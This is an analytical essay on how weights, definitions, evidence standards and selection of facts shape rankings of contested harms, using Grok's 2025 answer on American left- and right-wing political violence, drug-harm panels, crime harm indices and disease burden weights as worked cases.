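# Value judgments in factual answers to contested social questions, and the neutrality of AI assistants

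## Factual questions whose answers depend on values

Some factual questions can't be answered from facts alone, such as which of two political movements is more violent or which drug does the most damage. Answering them requires comparing different kinds of harm that share no common unit, so whoever answers has to decide which kinds to count and how much each one matters. That decision is a value judgment, meaning a judgment about what is good, bad or important rather than about what is the case. The problem is much older than computers, but very large numbers of people now put their questions to AI assistants, and many of them hope for a neutral answer.

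An exchange on X shows the difficulty. On 17 June 2025, a pseudonymous political account posted that support for "the violent Democrat Party" had collapsed. Another user replied and tagged Grok, an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers publicly on X, to ask, "since 2016 has the left or right been more violent?" Donald Trump first won the presidency in 2016. Emotions were high at the time of the exchange because three days earlier a gunman in Minnesota had killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic state legislator, and her husband.

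Grok replied that "data suggests right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025). It cited the US Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 and mass shootings such as the one in El Paso in 2019. It said left-wing violence was rising but was "less lethal, often targeting property", a line quoted in full in The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a 'major fail'*. It ended by saying that "precise attribution remains contentious due to varying definitions of violence." Late the same day, Musk wrote, "Major fail, as this is objectively false." He said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and added, "Working on it."

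Neither the question nor the objection specified a countable measure of harm, such as deaths, injuries, incidents or property damage. "More violent" could refer to any of these. Grok's reply used two of them, incidents ("frequent") and deaths ("deadly"). It mentioned property damage only as a sign that left-wing violence was less lethal, and it left out injuries. Perhaps most people would choose the same way, since most people think a killing is far worse than a burnt shop, but that view about what matters doesn't come from the data.

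Musk's "objectively false" has the same gap, because the post gave no figures and no measure on which the left came out worse. The remark about legacy media might mean that reporters and researchers miss left-wing attacks or misclassify them, which someone could check. It might instead mean that the arson of 2020 deserved more weight than Grok's reply gave it. The word "objectively" suits only the first complaint, because checking could not settle the second.

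### Counts, rankings and policies

"How many people did political attackers kill in the United States in 2020?" is a counting question. People can answer it by adding up cases once they agree on what makes an attack political. "Has the left or the right been more violent?" is a ranking question, meaning a question about which of several groups, acts or things is worse, more violent or more harmful. "Should the FBI move agents from one kind of extremism to another?" is a policy question, about what somebody should do, and the answer obviously depends on aims and costs as well as facts.

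People easily mistake ranking questions for counting questions, which they rarely do with policy questions. This is partly because "more violent" has the same grammatical form as "taller" or "heavier", although height and weight can each be measured on a single scale and violence cannot. Any good answer to a ranking question also contains counts. A reader who checks the number of deaths and finds it correct may feel that the ranking has been confirmed too, when the count is only one of the things it depends on.

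People also treat data as a sign that information is factual. AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 US adults in the summer of 2026 for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). It found that 60% were very or extremely likely to consider information factual if it was based on data, a larger share than for any other characteristic in the survey, including verification by scientists (49%). About three-quarters said they rely on facts more than on their values when it comes to crime, and about half said the same even about abortion. The survey also found that 62% thought it was easy to understand the difference between fact and opinion. Answers to ranking questions are harder to classify, because a single adjective can combine a fact with a value judgment.

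Counting alone can sometimes settle a ranking question. If one side is worse on every measure under consideration, a condition called dominance, it ranks worse however the measures are weighted. "More frequent and deadly" sounds like a claim of dominance, but Grok's reply also mentioned property damage, on which the order might be different.

### Where values enter

Values can enter an answer to a ranking question through weights, definitions, standards of evidence and the selection of facts.

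A weight is the importance someone gives to one unit of a measure when combining several measures. Journalists and Grok have both drawn on a database of domestic terrorism kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The database counts the burning of a Minneapolis police station in 2020 as one far-left incident and no deaths. The weight this fire should get in a total for "violence" depends on how many such fires, if any number, would be as bad as one killing.

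Definitions determine what each measure includes and which side it is attributed to. CSIS put the "boogaloo" movement, a loose set of anti-government extremists, in the category "other". Many experts call the movement right-wing, and the Milwaukee Independent noted that classifying it that way would have raised the right's share of attacks. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), sorts cases by specific ideologies such as white supremacy or militant anarchism instead of by left and right. Anyone using that dataset to compare left and right first has to decide which ideologies belong to which side. Datasets also have to define what counts as one incident. CSIS treats the Capitol riot as one far-right incident among eleven in January 2021, although Trump later pardoned some 1,500 people over it. Measuring how many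 people took part in violence requires a different count.

A standard of evidence sets how sure analysts must be before they count a case. According to the Milwaukee Independent, some sources recorded more than 100 far-right vehicle attacks at protests in 2020, and CSIS verified 11 of them as terrorist attacks. Analysts often could not establish the driver's motive, which kept them from verifying more. Loosening the standard would miss fewer real attacks but include more drivers who panicked, and the evidence cannot show which mistake is worse.

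Selection means choosing which true things to mention. Grok's reply mentioned El Paso and the Capitol. Some conservatives would have pointed to the murder of Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and the shooting of two Israeli embassy staff in Washington, both of which appear in The Daily Beast's *Musk Rages at His Own AI for Its Take on Right-Wing Violence*. All four events happened, but readers will get a different impression depending on which pair they see. The person asking also selects by choosing a time period. A question about the years since 2016 leaves out the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people and would be included in a question about the years since 1994, when the CSIS records begin.

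Analysts can make these choices in good faith. An analyst who classifies the boogaloo movement as "other" may simply find it hard to place, but another competent analyst with the same information could have classified it differently.

The same exchange also contains plain factual errors, which are a separate problem. When a user asked whether Grok agreed with Musk, it gave figures for the period since 2016: 267 incidents and 91 deaths from the right, against 66 incidents and 19 deaths from the left. All four numbers match a Washington Post analysis of CSIS data in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The rise of domestic terrorism is fueled mostly by far-right extremists* (2021), but that analysis covers 2015 to January 2021 and counts plots as well as attacks. Grok's reply therefore had the wrong starting year and no data for the last four years of the period in question. People who disagree completely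 about arson and murder can accept that correction without changing their values.

The line between error and judgment is not always clear, even for professionals. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied requests on X for Grok and Perplexity to check posts, and compared the assistants' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* (2026) gives updated results for 188 posts, in which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Some of that disagreement is surely error, but some probably comes from different views of what a post was claiming, or of how misleading a post must be to count as false.

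### What an AI assistant is and what shapes its answers

An AI assistant, or chatbot, takes a request in ordinary language and writes a reply. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and xAI's Grok, which launched in November 2023. Each uses a large language model, a very large mathematical function that estimates from the text so far which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. The assistant writes its reply by repeating that step many times. If Grok's replies give more weight to deaths than to fires, that pattern comes from how xAI built and instructed the model, and xAI did not have to specify how many fires equal one death.

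Developers start by training a model on a large body of text, which in Grok's case includes posts on X. If the people who wrote that text mostly used "violent" for killings and seldom for vandalism, the model's replies will tend to do the same. In the next stage, preference tuning, people or another model judge which of several answers is better, and the developer trains the model further on those judgments. The judges' standards for fairness, helpfulness and length then affect replies on subjects they never saw. Once the assistant is in use, its replies also depend on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company or developer gives the model before the user's message and that users often never see. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI added an instruction to assume that some media information is biased. Many assistants also run a search while preparing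 a reply and draw on the results as well as their training. Grok, for example, can use current posts on X.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, asked specialists how much these influences matter. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, said that all models are "'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences". Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said that a single sentence in the instructions can fundamentally change how such a system responds. The June exchange does not show which influence led Grok to measure violence by incidents and deaths. Musk, in his phrase about legacy media, was in effect guessing that the cause was the training text or the retrieved sources. The format may also have contributed, because Grok's replies on X are often under 450 characters, which leaves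 little room to explain a choice of measure.

### How far one assistant's answer reaches

A newspaper columnist who thinks arson is worse than most people do will influence some readers, but they know who wrote the column and can read another columnist who disagrees. An AI assistant's reply has no named author, and the same model serves everyone who uses the product. A change to its training or system prompt can therefore alter the replies to all of them at once.

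The potential audience is large. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Most of these people are not asking about politics. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots. About four in ten use them to search for information and 13% to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, so many people see AI-written answers without going to an assistant. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year and was 17% in the youngest age group. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

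The numbers are smaller for politics. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of US adults used chatbots for election information in October 2026, a few weeks before the midterms. AP-NORC found that 11% get information about the government from a chatbot at least daily. Only 7% put much trust in what chatbots tell them about the government, the lowest figure for any source in the poll.

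By these figures, few people yet use assistants as their main political guide. How people use the answers is a stronger reason for concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that voters have begun to treat assistants as "nonpartisan researchers", and a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable. Roughly half of these users do not regularly click through to the original source. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through.

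The answers can also change people's beliefs. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. A ranking presented as a fact-check, as Grok's verdict on the left and the right was, would presumably have the same influence.

Few such verdicts attract attention from anyone like Musk. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that 38% touched on politics. The median reply got 44 views and no likes or responses. Each reply matters far less than a newspaper column, but any critic can read a column that makes a lopsided choice of measure. When an assistant makes the same choice, it is spread across thousands of conversations that few people besides the asker will see.

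## How several kinds of harm become one ranking

To rank options that cause several kinds of harm, people can score each option on each measure, multiply every score by a weight, and add up the results. If H is the total harm, h1, h2 and so on are the scores, and w1, w2 and so on are the weights, the formula is

H = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + …

and the option with the largest H ranks as the worst. Counting can supply the scores but not the weights. Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight doubles every total.

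Suppose group A killed 10 people and set fire to 40 buildings, while group B killed 4 people and set fire to 100 buildings. Let one death be as bad as r fires. A's total is then 10r + 40 and B's is 4r + 100, and the two are equal when r is 10, which is called the reversal point. A ranks as more harmful if a death is worse than ten fires, and B does if it is less bad. Few people who call one group "more violent" have an exact r in mind, but they are still committed to a value on one side of the reversal point.

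If A had set 120 fires instead of 40, it would dominate B, and there would be no reversal point. But dominance holds only for the measures being compared. If B had injured more people than A, adding injuries to the comparison would end A's dominance. Leaving out a measure, as Grok's reply did with injuries, has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

Changing the scale of a measure also changes its effective weight. Analysts often give the worst option on each measure 100 points and score the others in proportion. In the original example, A would get 100 for deaths and 40 for fires, B would get 40 and 100, and equal weights would produce a tie at 140. Each death adds 10 points and each fire adds 1, so these apparently neutral weights count a death as ten fires only because of the largest numbers in the data. If the analysts then include group C, which killed nobody and set 200 fires,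 each fire adds only half a point. A's total falls to 120 and B's to 90, so A ranks as worse than B although neither group has done anything new. To avoid this, analysts have to reconsider the weights whenever the scale changes.

### Ranking without exact weights

Nobody has to settle on one exact value of r. The economist Amartya Sen worked out an alternative for adding up different people's welfare in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). His example was Nero playing the fiddle while Rome burned. Nobody knows exactly how Nero's delight compares with the suffering of other Romans, but total welfare went down on any plausible comparison. Sen's method keeps all the plausible weights and ranks two options only if they come in the same order under all of those weights. It leaves other pairs unranked, so the result is a partial ordering.

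This table gives the totals for the three invented groups, measured in fires.

| Fires as bad as one death | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 120 | 200 |
| 12 | 160 | 148 | 200 |
| 20 | 240 | 180 | 200 |
| 30 | 340 | 220 | 200 |

If reasonable people put r between 20 and 30, they all agree that A is the worst. The order of B and C reverses at 25, so they disagree about that pair and it stays unranked. If the reasonable range starts at 5 instead, no pair of groups has a settled order. Deciding which weights are reasonable is itself a value judgment, but people can often agree that r is above 20 even when they can't agree on its exact value.

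### The British drug-harm study

Some researchers choose exact weights and publish them. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes a one-day meeting in June 2010 at which a committee of British drug specialists, independent of the government, compared 20 drugs. Nine of their 16 criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as injury, crime and economic cost. On each criterion, they gave the most harmful drug 100 points and scored the others in proportion.

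A score of 100 means only that a drug is the worst of the 20 on that criterion, and being worst for environmental damage may matter less than being worst for crime. The panel therefore used swing weighting, which compares the step from 0 to 100 on one scale with the same step on another. For each step, the members considered two questions: how big is the difference in harm, and "how much do you care about ..." Economic cost received 12.8% of the total weight, slightly more than the two criteria for users' deaths together (11.5%). The members were comparing the whole economic cost of the costliest drug with the deadliness of the deadliest one, so these weights don't mean that they valued money above lives.

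The weighted scores for the three most harmful drugs were:

| Drug | Harm to users (weight 46%) | Harm to others (weight 54%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol ranked first overall, although heroin and crack both scored higher for harm to users. Dividing each part-score by its weight gives crack 80.4 out of 100 for harm to users and alcohol 56.5, a lead of 23.9 for crack. On harm to others, alcohol leads by 53.7. If w is the weight on harm to users, the totals are equal when 23.9w = 53.7(1 − w), so w is about 0.69. Nutt and colleagues likewise report that this weight would have to rise from 46% to nearly 70% before crack took first place. Alcohol can therefore stay first despite modest disagreement about the weights, but someone who thinks that only harm to users matters would put crack first.

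Researchers can partly check the scores against other data. For five drugs, the panel's scores for deadliness correlated with death statistics at 0.98 or higher. Nutt and colleagues acknowledge that no such check exists for the weights.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, object that the public can't simply delegate the weighting to scientists, whose values may differ from those of voters. They also describe problems that better weights would not fix. The panel scored harm to users per person, but it scored harm to others mostly for the country as a whole. As a result, tobacco, with 8.5 million British smokers, got 26 points, and the sedative GHB, with about 50,000 users, got 19. Adding scores also assumes that a harm matters equally whatever other harms accompany it. Dependence on a drug with no ill effects would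 not be a particular concern, but dependence on a dangerous drug keeps people taking it, so the two harms together are worse than their separate scores added up.

Panels in the European Union, Australia and New Zealand later used the same method and also put alcohol first. But Broman and colleagues (2026) report in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* that 17 American experts put fentanyl first with 90 points, followed by methamphetamine, crack and heroin, with alcohol fifth at 73. Fentanyl stayed first even when the researchers gave harm to users a weight of zero, so people who disagree about how much that harm matters could still accept fentanyl's rank. The American panel also considered the number of users when scoring harm to users, which answers part of the complaint about tobacco.

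The agreement between panels is weaker evidence than it seems, because the panels were not independent. Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* that one senior author took part in all five earlier rankings they found. Lawrence Phillips, a co-author of the British study, also ran the American meeting.

Different weights do not always change the ranking much. *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* reports that applying weights from European experts made no relevant difference to the order of drugs, whether experts or users had scored them. This would be expected if the measures rise and fall together, so that the drugs that kill the most users also break up the most families. Weights matter more when one option is worse than another on some measures and better on others,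 as with alcohol and crack.

AI assistants can give similar rankings. When Näslund and colleagues gave a survey on 28 drugs to medical students and to the 2023 version of ChatGPT, ChatGPT's ratings were closer to the expert panels' ratings than the students' were. The study does not show why, but if the model learned from the published rankings, it may have passed on the panels' weights to users who did not know about those weights.

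### Crime weights from sentencing guidelines

*The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) takes its weights from the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales. Each offence's weight is the number of days in prison the guidelines recommend as a starting point for a first offender. A homicide has a weight of 5,475, a rape 1,825, a robbery 365, a home burglary 20 and a shop theft 2. One homicide therefore counts as much as three rapes, 15 robberies or about 2,700 shop thefts.

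Sherman and colleagues wanted weights with democratic authority, and Parliament had delegated the guidelines to a council of judges and other experts. They also wanted weights that were free to use and consistent from year to year. Between 2002–03 and 2011–12, the number of crimes in their comparison fell by 37%, but the harm index by only 21%. Vehicle theft had dropped sharply, while the most serious assaults had hardly changed and recorded rapes had increased.

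The index excludes offences that police discover through their own efforts, such as most drug offences, because the total would otherwise rise whenever police made more arrests. This is a reasonable concern about measurement, but excluding those offences gives the harm they cause a weight of zero.

The UK's Office for National Statistics publishes a rival index, the Crime Severity Score, which uses the average sentence courts actually impose. Ashby (2017), in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity*, applied both indices to the crimes recorded in 2015–16. Rape made up 36.3% of all harm on the Cambridge index and 20.1% on the official one. Home burglary made up 2.1% on the Cambridge index and 16.1% on the official one. The West Midlands ranked third among police areas for harm per resident on the Cambridge index and 17th on the official one. If the government had allocated a quarter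 of central police funding by measured harm, the choice of index would have changed the annual budgets of 33 of the 43 forces by more than £1 million each.

Ashby found no reason to prefer either index. Average sentences reflect things other than harm, such as previous convictions and guilty pleas, but starting points can miss features that usually make an offence worse. Average sentences may also carry bias into the weights. *The risk of negative feedback loops in some weighted measures of crime harm* (2024) cites research on drug cases in which the odds of imprisonment were more than twice as high for defendants from ethnic minorities as for white defendants. Harsher sentences raise the official weight for drug crime, and police who rely on that weight may then concentrate on areas with more minority residents. The weight for drug trafficking rose from 513 to 667, although sentences for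 many other serious offences were also getting longer. The article found no evidence of the same problem in the Cambridge index.

The people who maintain an index still have to use judgment when its weights come from an official source. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* explains that the February 2026 update used the weights of "near" offences where no guideline existed. Fines kept their scores of 1, 2 or 3 points, partly because a recalculation would have given the largest fines the same score as community orders, which are a more serious penalty.

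### Health weights from surveys

The Global Burden of Disease study compares the damage done by illnesses and injuries around the world. It measures harm in disability-adjusted life years, each equivalent to one lost year of healthy life. A death counts as the years the person could otherwise have expected to live, and a year of illness counts as a fraction of a lost year. The study gets this fraction, called the disability weight, from the public. It runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death.

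*Estimating distributions of health state severity for the global burden of disease study* describes the surveys behind the 2010 weights. Researchers surveyed the public in the United States, Peru, Bangladesh, Indonesia and Tanzania, and people from 167 countries online. Respondents read short descriptions of two health problems and chose the healthier outcome. A statistical model then placed the two conditions close together if opinion split evenly, and further apart the more respondents agreed.

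These comparisons can't show how close any condition is to death. To measure that, researchers ask people to compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that prevent larger numbers of non-fatal illnesses. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* took its link between illness and death from the global study instead of asking Dutch respondents, because such questions had produced poor-quality answers in earlier web surveys. The comparison is one of the hardest to survey, but it matters most when money has to be divided between fatal and non-fatal diseases.

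The answers vary between populations. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* surveyed 37,318 people and found that their weights correlated highly with the global weights overall, but differed by more than a factor of two for 55 of 226 conditions. A difference of that size can reverse a ranking. Suppose one disease causes the loss of 100,000 years of life through early death, and another kills nobody but causes 600,000 years of illness. With a disability weight of 0.1, the non-fatal disease counts as 60,000 lost years and ranks below the fatal one, but with a weight of 0.2 it counts as 120,000 and ranks above it.

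The wording of the question also matters. Disability weights are meant to measure loss of health, not loss of welfare. Respondents who agree about which of two people is healthier may disagree about whose life is going worse.

### Whether the weights are arbitrary

The drug panel, the sentencing council and the survey respondents all made judgments that no measurement could prove wrong. As Broman and colleagues write, "data cannot provide weights." A critic could conclude that such weights are arbitrary and that researchers should stick to counting.

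But a plain count is also a weighted sum, with every weight set to 1. Sherman and colleagues point out that shop theft had 560 times as much influence as murder on the crime total for 2012–13, because police recorded 308,325 shop thefts and 551 murders. Hardly anyone believes that a murder and a shop theft are equally bad, yet each adds one to the total. David Nutt made a similar argument in reply to Caulkins and colleagues. According to Medical Xpress (2011), he said that every legal classification of drugs already reduces each drug's harms to one point on a scale.

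This is a good reply to anyone who offers a raw total as the neutral option. It works less well against Caulkins and colleagues, who would publish no total. They recommend a harm matrix, a table with a row for each drug and a column for each kind of harm. Policymakers would still have to weigh the harms when they choose a law, but they could use their own weights and see the trade-offs.

The reply also doesn't show that any particular set of weights is correct. But calling the weights "arbitrary" wrongly suggests that any other numbers would have done just as well. The two English crime indices differ greatly, but both give murder at least 200 times the weight of harassment. A partial ordering based on both would keep that judgment, and would not rank two police areas against each other if the indices put them in opposite orders.

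### Harms that may not be comparable

Some people would say that no number of fires could be as bad as a death. This is still a way of comparing them, because it ranks groups by deaths and uses fires only to break ties. In the invented example, it puts A first, B second and C third, as does any value of r above 25. But applied consistently to other harms, the rule would make one death worse than any number of people being blinded, which many would find hard to accept.

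A more radical view is that some harms can't be ranked against each other at all. A test for this from the philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) can be adapted to harms. Suppose someone thinks that killing one person is neither more nor less bad than burning down 50 empty homes. If the two were exactly equal, burning 51 homes would be worse than the killing. Most people who thought this about 50 homes would think the same about 51, which suggests that they never considered the two harms equal.

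Philosophers disagree about what this proves. There may be an exact tipping point that nobody can identify, or "worse" may be too vague to have one. Ruth Chang argues in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) that two things can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal.

Partial orderings are compatible with any of these explanations, because they leave the pair unranked whatever the reason. They can still rank some groups when the harms are incomparable. Even if deaths and fires can't be weighed against each other, a group that caused more of both did more harm. When each group is worse on one measure, a person who believes the harms are incomparable can report both counts but has no basis for calling either group worse overall.

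## Worked case: has the American left or right been more violent?

The question a user asked Grok in June 2025 became a national argument that September, when a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university and President Trump blamed the "radical left". People on both sides have since relied on or attacked two counts of political violence. One is *Politically Motivated Killers* (2026), by Alex Nowrasteh for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A rougher version appeared the day after Kirk's death. The other, CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), by Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe, uses a later version of the database behind Grok's figures.

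### What each dataset counts

CSIS and the Cato Institute both define terrorism as the use or threat of violence by people who are not acting for a government. CSIS also requires the violence to be premeditated and to pursue political goals "by creating a broad psychological impact". The Cato Institute includes religious and social goals as well, and requires the attacker to pursue them through coercion, fear or intimidation.

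The two definitions are close, but the analysts count different things. CSIS counts attacks and disrupted plots, and lists 750 from January 1994 to 4 July 2025. At Cato, Nowrasteh counts only attackers who killed at least one person between 1975 and 2025, which gives 208 killers and 3,577 victims. A firebombing that hurts nobody can therefore be included in the CSIS total but not in Cato's.

Nowrasteh also counts a killing only if politics motivated it. Richard Poplawski, a white nationalist, shot and killed three Pittsburgh police officers in 2009 after his mother called them to remove him from her property. Nowrasteh leaves these killings out because Poplawski's beliefs did not seem to have inspired them.

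Four people separately coded the ideology of each killer in the Cato data, and they agreed 95.7% of the time. Since coders would sometimes agree by chance, Nowrasteh also reports Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P₀ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected from random coding. The result was 0.939, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 30% of the time. So the coders applied the categories in nearly the same way. That doesn't make the categories correct, because four coders who all follow a rule that puts a certain belief on the right will agree perfectly about it.

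Neither dataset can show whether the Democratic Party deserves the label "the violent Democrat Party" that the post on X gave it. CSIS warns that its categories of left-wing and right-wing terrorism do not correspond to the main parties, or to the overwhelming majority of liberals and conservatives.

### Two attacks that account for most of the deaths

Nowrasteh presents the deaths with every attack included, then without the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then without the Oklahoma City bombing as well.

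| Deaths, 1975–2025 | Islamist | Right-wing | Left-wing | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 3,118 | 363 | 68 | 28 | 3,577 |
| Without 9/11 | 139 | 363 | 68 | 28 | 598 |
| Without 9/11 and Oklahoma City | 139 | 195 | 68 | 28 | 430 |

If 9/11 is included, Islamists caused 87% of the deaths and the right caused 10%. If it is excluded, the shares are 23% and 61%, so the choice determines which ideology was deadliest. The right caused more deaths than the left in every row of the table, but the ratio falls from 5.3:1 to 2.9:1 when the Oklahoma City bombing is excluded.

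To identify outliers, Nowrasteh takes the logarithm of each attack's death toll and measures how far it lies from the median, in units of typical variation. Any attack more than 3.5 units away counts as an outlier. Only Oklahoma City, at 4.31, and 9/11, at 7.31, pass that threshold. The rule is transparent, but whether to use it depends on the purpose. Someone studying what most attacks are like, or whether they are becoming deadlier, has good reason to remove two events that obscure the pattern in the rest. That reason doesn't apply to counting how many people each side has killed, because removing Oklahoma City would leave 168 deaths out of the total.

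The September version left out 9/11 but kept Oklahoma City. The Washington Examiner's *Liberals rely on skewed studies to claim right-wing violence is more common* (2025) objected that this inflated the right's share of the killing. This criticism of the share was fair, and Nowrasteh's preferred analysis now excludes both attacks. But it doesn't affect the comparison between left and right, because the 9/11 hijackers belonged to neither.

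Nowrasteh acknowledges that a single attack could reverse the order of even the preferred totals, and he tells partisans not to use the numbers against their opponents. Right-wing attackers killed 127 more people than left-wing attackers did, a smaller number than Timothy McVeigh's bomb killed in Oklahoma City. A single attack has less effect on a count of the periods in which each group was deadliest. Of the 17 three-year periods since 1975, right-wing attackers were the deadliest in eight, Islamists in five and left-wing attackers in three, with one tie.

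### Why Cato counts only killings

Most of the Cato Institute's reasons for using deaths alone concern measurement. Police and reporters rarely miss a murder, and there is little dispute about how many people died. Injuries are harder to compare because they range from scratches to amputations. Anyone counting incidents must decide whether to treat a man whom police stop just before an attack the same as one who loses his nerve. A few attacks dominate the total for property damage even more than they dominate the total for deaths. Nowrasteh estimates that 9/11, Oklahoma City and the 1993 World Trade Center bombing caused well over 99% of the damage.

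Nowrasteh also rejects combined measures, such as a University of Chicago project's count of threats and attacks against members of Congress. "How many threats equal one physical assault?" Nowrasteh asks, and how many assaults equal one murder? Any answer would rest on contestable assumptions. But counting only deaths also rests on a contestable assumption, that no number of threats or assaults equals one murder.

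The Washington Examiner makes the corresponding objection from the right, that a count of deaths ignores arson, assault and vandalism, which it describes as typical tactics of militant antifascists. The CSIS data partly support this, since 20 of the 35 left-wing attacks in the past decade relied mainly on arson or incendiary devices. If left-wing attackers mostly set fires and right-wing attackers more often shoot people, a count of deaths will miss much of the left-wing violence. This doesn't show that the left is more violent, but comparing the two sides requires a judgment about how bad the fires are, and Nowrasteh's reasons for preferring deaths are mostly about how easy they are to count.

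Whether some victims should count more than others is a similar problem. The assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert F. Kennedy were only three murders, but they set off riots and changed national politics. Nowrasteh finds it "intuitively appealing" to give such killings extra weight and would do so if there were a consistent and transparent method, but without one he counts every death equally. The extra weight would have to be very large to change Cato's order. If Kirk's death is among the left's 68, it would have to count as 128 ordinary deaths to bring the left level with the right, even with no extra weight for any of the right's victims. Someone worried about the country's stability might still think one assassination matters more than a mass shooting, but they would be comparing political consequences instead of loss of life.

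Vice President J. D. Vance used yet another measure. He called it "a statistical fact" that political violence is a bigger problem on the left, citing polls in which people on the left more often said it could be justified. Nowrasteh replies that respondents often have something else in mind. When the political scientist Ryan Kennedy asked people what they had been thinking of, many who had endorsed political violence described court orders, the American Revolution or the French Resistance. This is a good reason to distrust the polls as a measure of support for murder. Even an accurate poll would measure attitudes rather than which side had been more violent.

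### Six months in which the order depends on the weights

In its best-known finding, CSIS counted five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident between 1 January and 4 July 2025, and reported that left-wing attacks had outnumbered right-wing ones for the first time in more than 30 years. A White House deputy press secretary soon posted a chart of the finding and blamed Democrats, according to *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), a critique in Just Security by the extremism researchers Michael Jensen and Amy Cooter.

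The five left-wing incidents killed nobody, as FactCheck.org points out in *What We Know About Political Violence in America* (2025). The right-wing incident killed two people, Melissa Hortman and her husband. The left had more incidents and the right caused more deaths, so which side ranks as more violent depends on how much weight each measure gets.

If one death is as bad as d incidents, the left's total is 5 and the right's is 1 + 2d. These are equal when d is 2, so the right ranks as more violent if a death is worse than two incidents, and the left does if it is less bad. The Minnesota shootings count both as an incident and through the deaths they caused, so the weight on an incident covers only what is bad about an attack apart from the deaths.

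Most people would probably put d well above 2. One of the five incidents was a night-time fire at the Republican Party's headquarters in New Mexico. In another, a woman carrying a knife and two Molotov cocktails walked up to police in Washington and told them she wanted to kill senior officials. Of the five, CSIS classed only that one as a disrupted plot, and leaving it out would lower the reversal point to 1.5.

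There is still a case for giving incidents more weight. *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism* (Byman and McCabe, 2025) notes that some leading scholars define terrorism by fear rather than fatalities, and an attack can frighten many people without killing anyone. Deaths also depend on luck. On 4 July, attackers outside an immigration detention centre in Alvarado, Texas, shot a police officer in the neck, and the officer survived. If the officer had died, the left's total would have been 5 + d, and the reversal point would have doubled to 4. People who use "violent" to describe what attackers try to do as well as what they achieve may not want the answer to depend so heavily on whether one officer survived.

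### The past decade, where the weights don't matter

Over a longer period, the right has been more violent by both measures, incidents and deaths. CSIS counted 41 left-wing incidents since 2016, and Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that CSIS counted 152 far-right incidents over the same period. Right-wing attacks killed 112 people in the past decade, and left-wing attacks killed 13. The right therefore ranks as more violent under any positive weights for the two measures.

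The older version of the database behind Grok's figures also has more right-wing incidents than left-wing ones, 267 to 66. The newer version has far fewer of both, although it covers a longer period. CSIS's *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) warns that the analysts have refined their rules and that users may not be able to replicate earlier figures. Stricter rules probably explain most of the drop. The right had about four times as many incidents as the left in both versions, which makes the difference more believable than either count would alone.

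The dominance covers only incidents and deaths, and only as CSIS defines an incident. Byman and McCabe generally exclude riots, which they regard as spontaneous, so their count omits most of the burning and looting that accompanied the protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020. Anyone who adds property damage as a third measure and attributes those riots to the left could find the left worse on that measure. There would then be a reversal point again, and people would have to decide how much property damage is as bad as the 99 deaths by which the right leads.

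### Which side an attack belongs to

All of these counts depend on classification, even the counts of deaths. CSIS attributes only two deaths to left-wing attackers between the start of 2020 and July 2025. The September version of the Cato study attributed 22% of 79 deaths since 2020 to them, or about 17. Kirk's murder accounts for at most one of the roughly 15 additional deaths. The deaths themselves are not disputed, so the rest of the difference must come from decisions about which killings were political and which side the killers were on.

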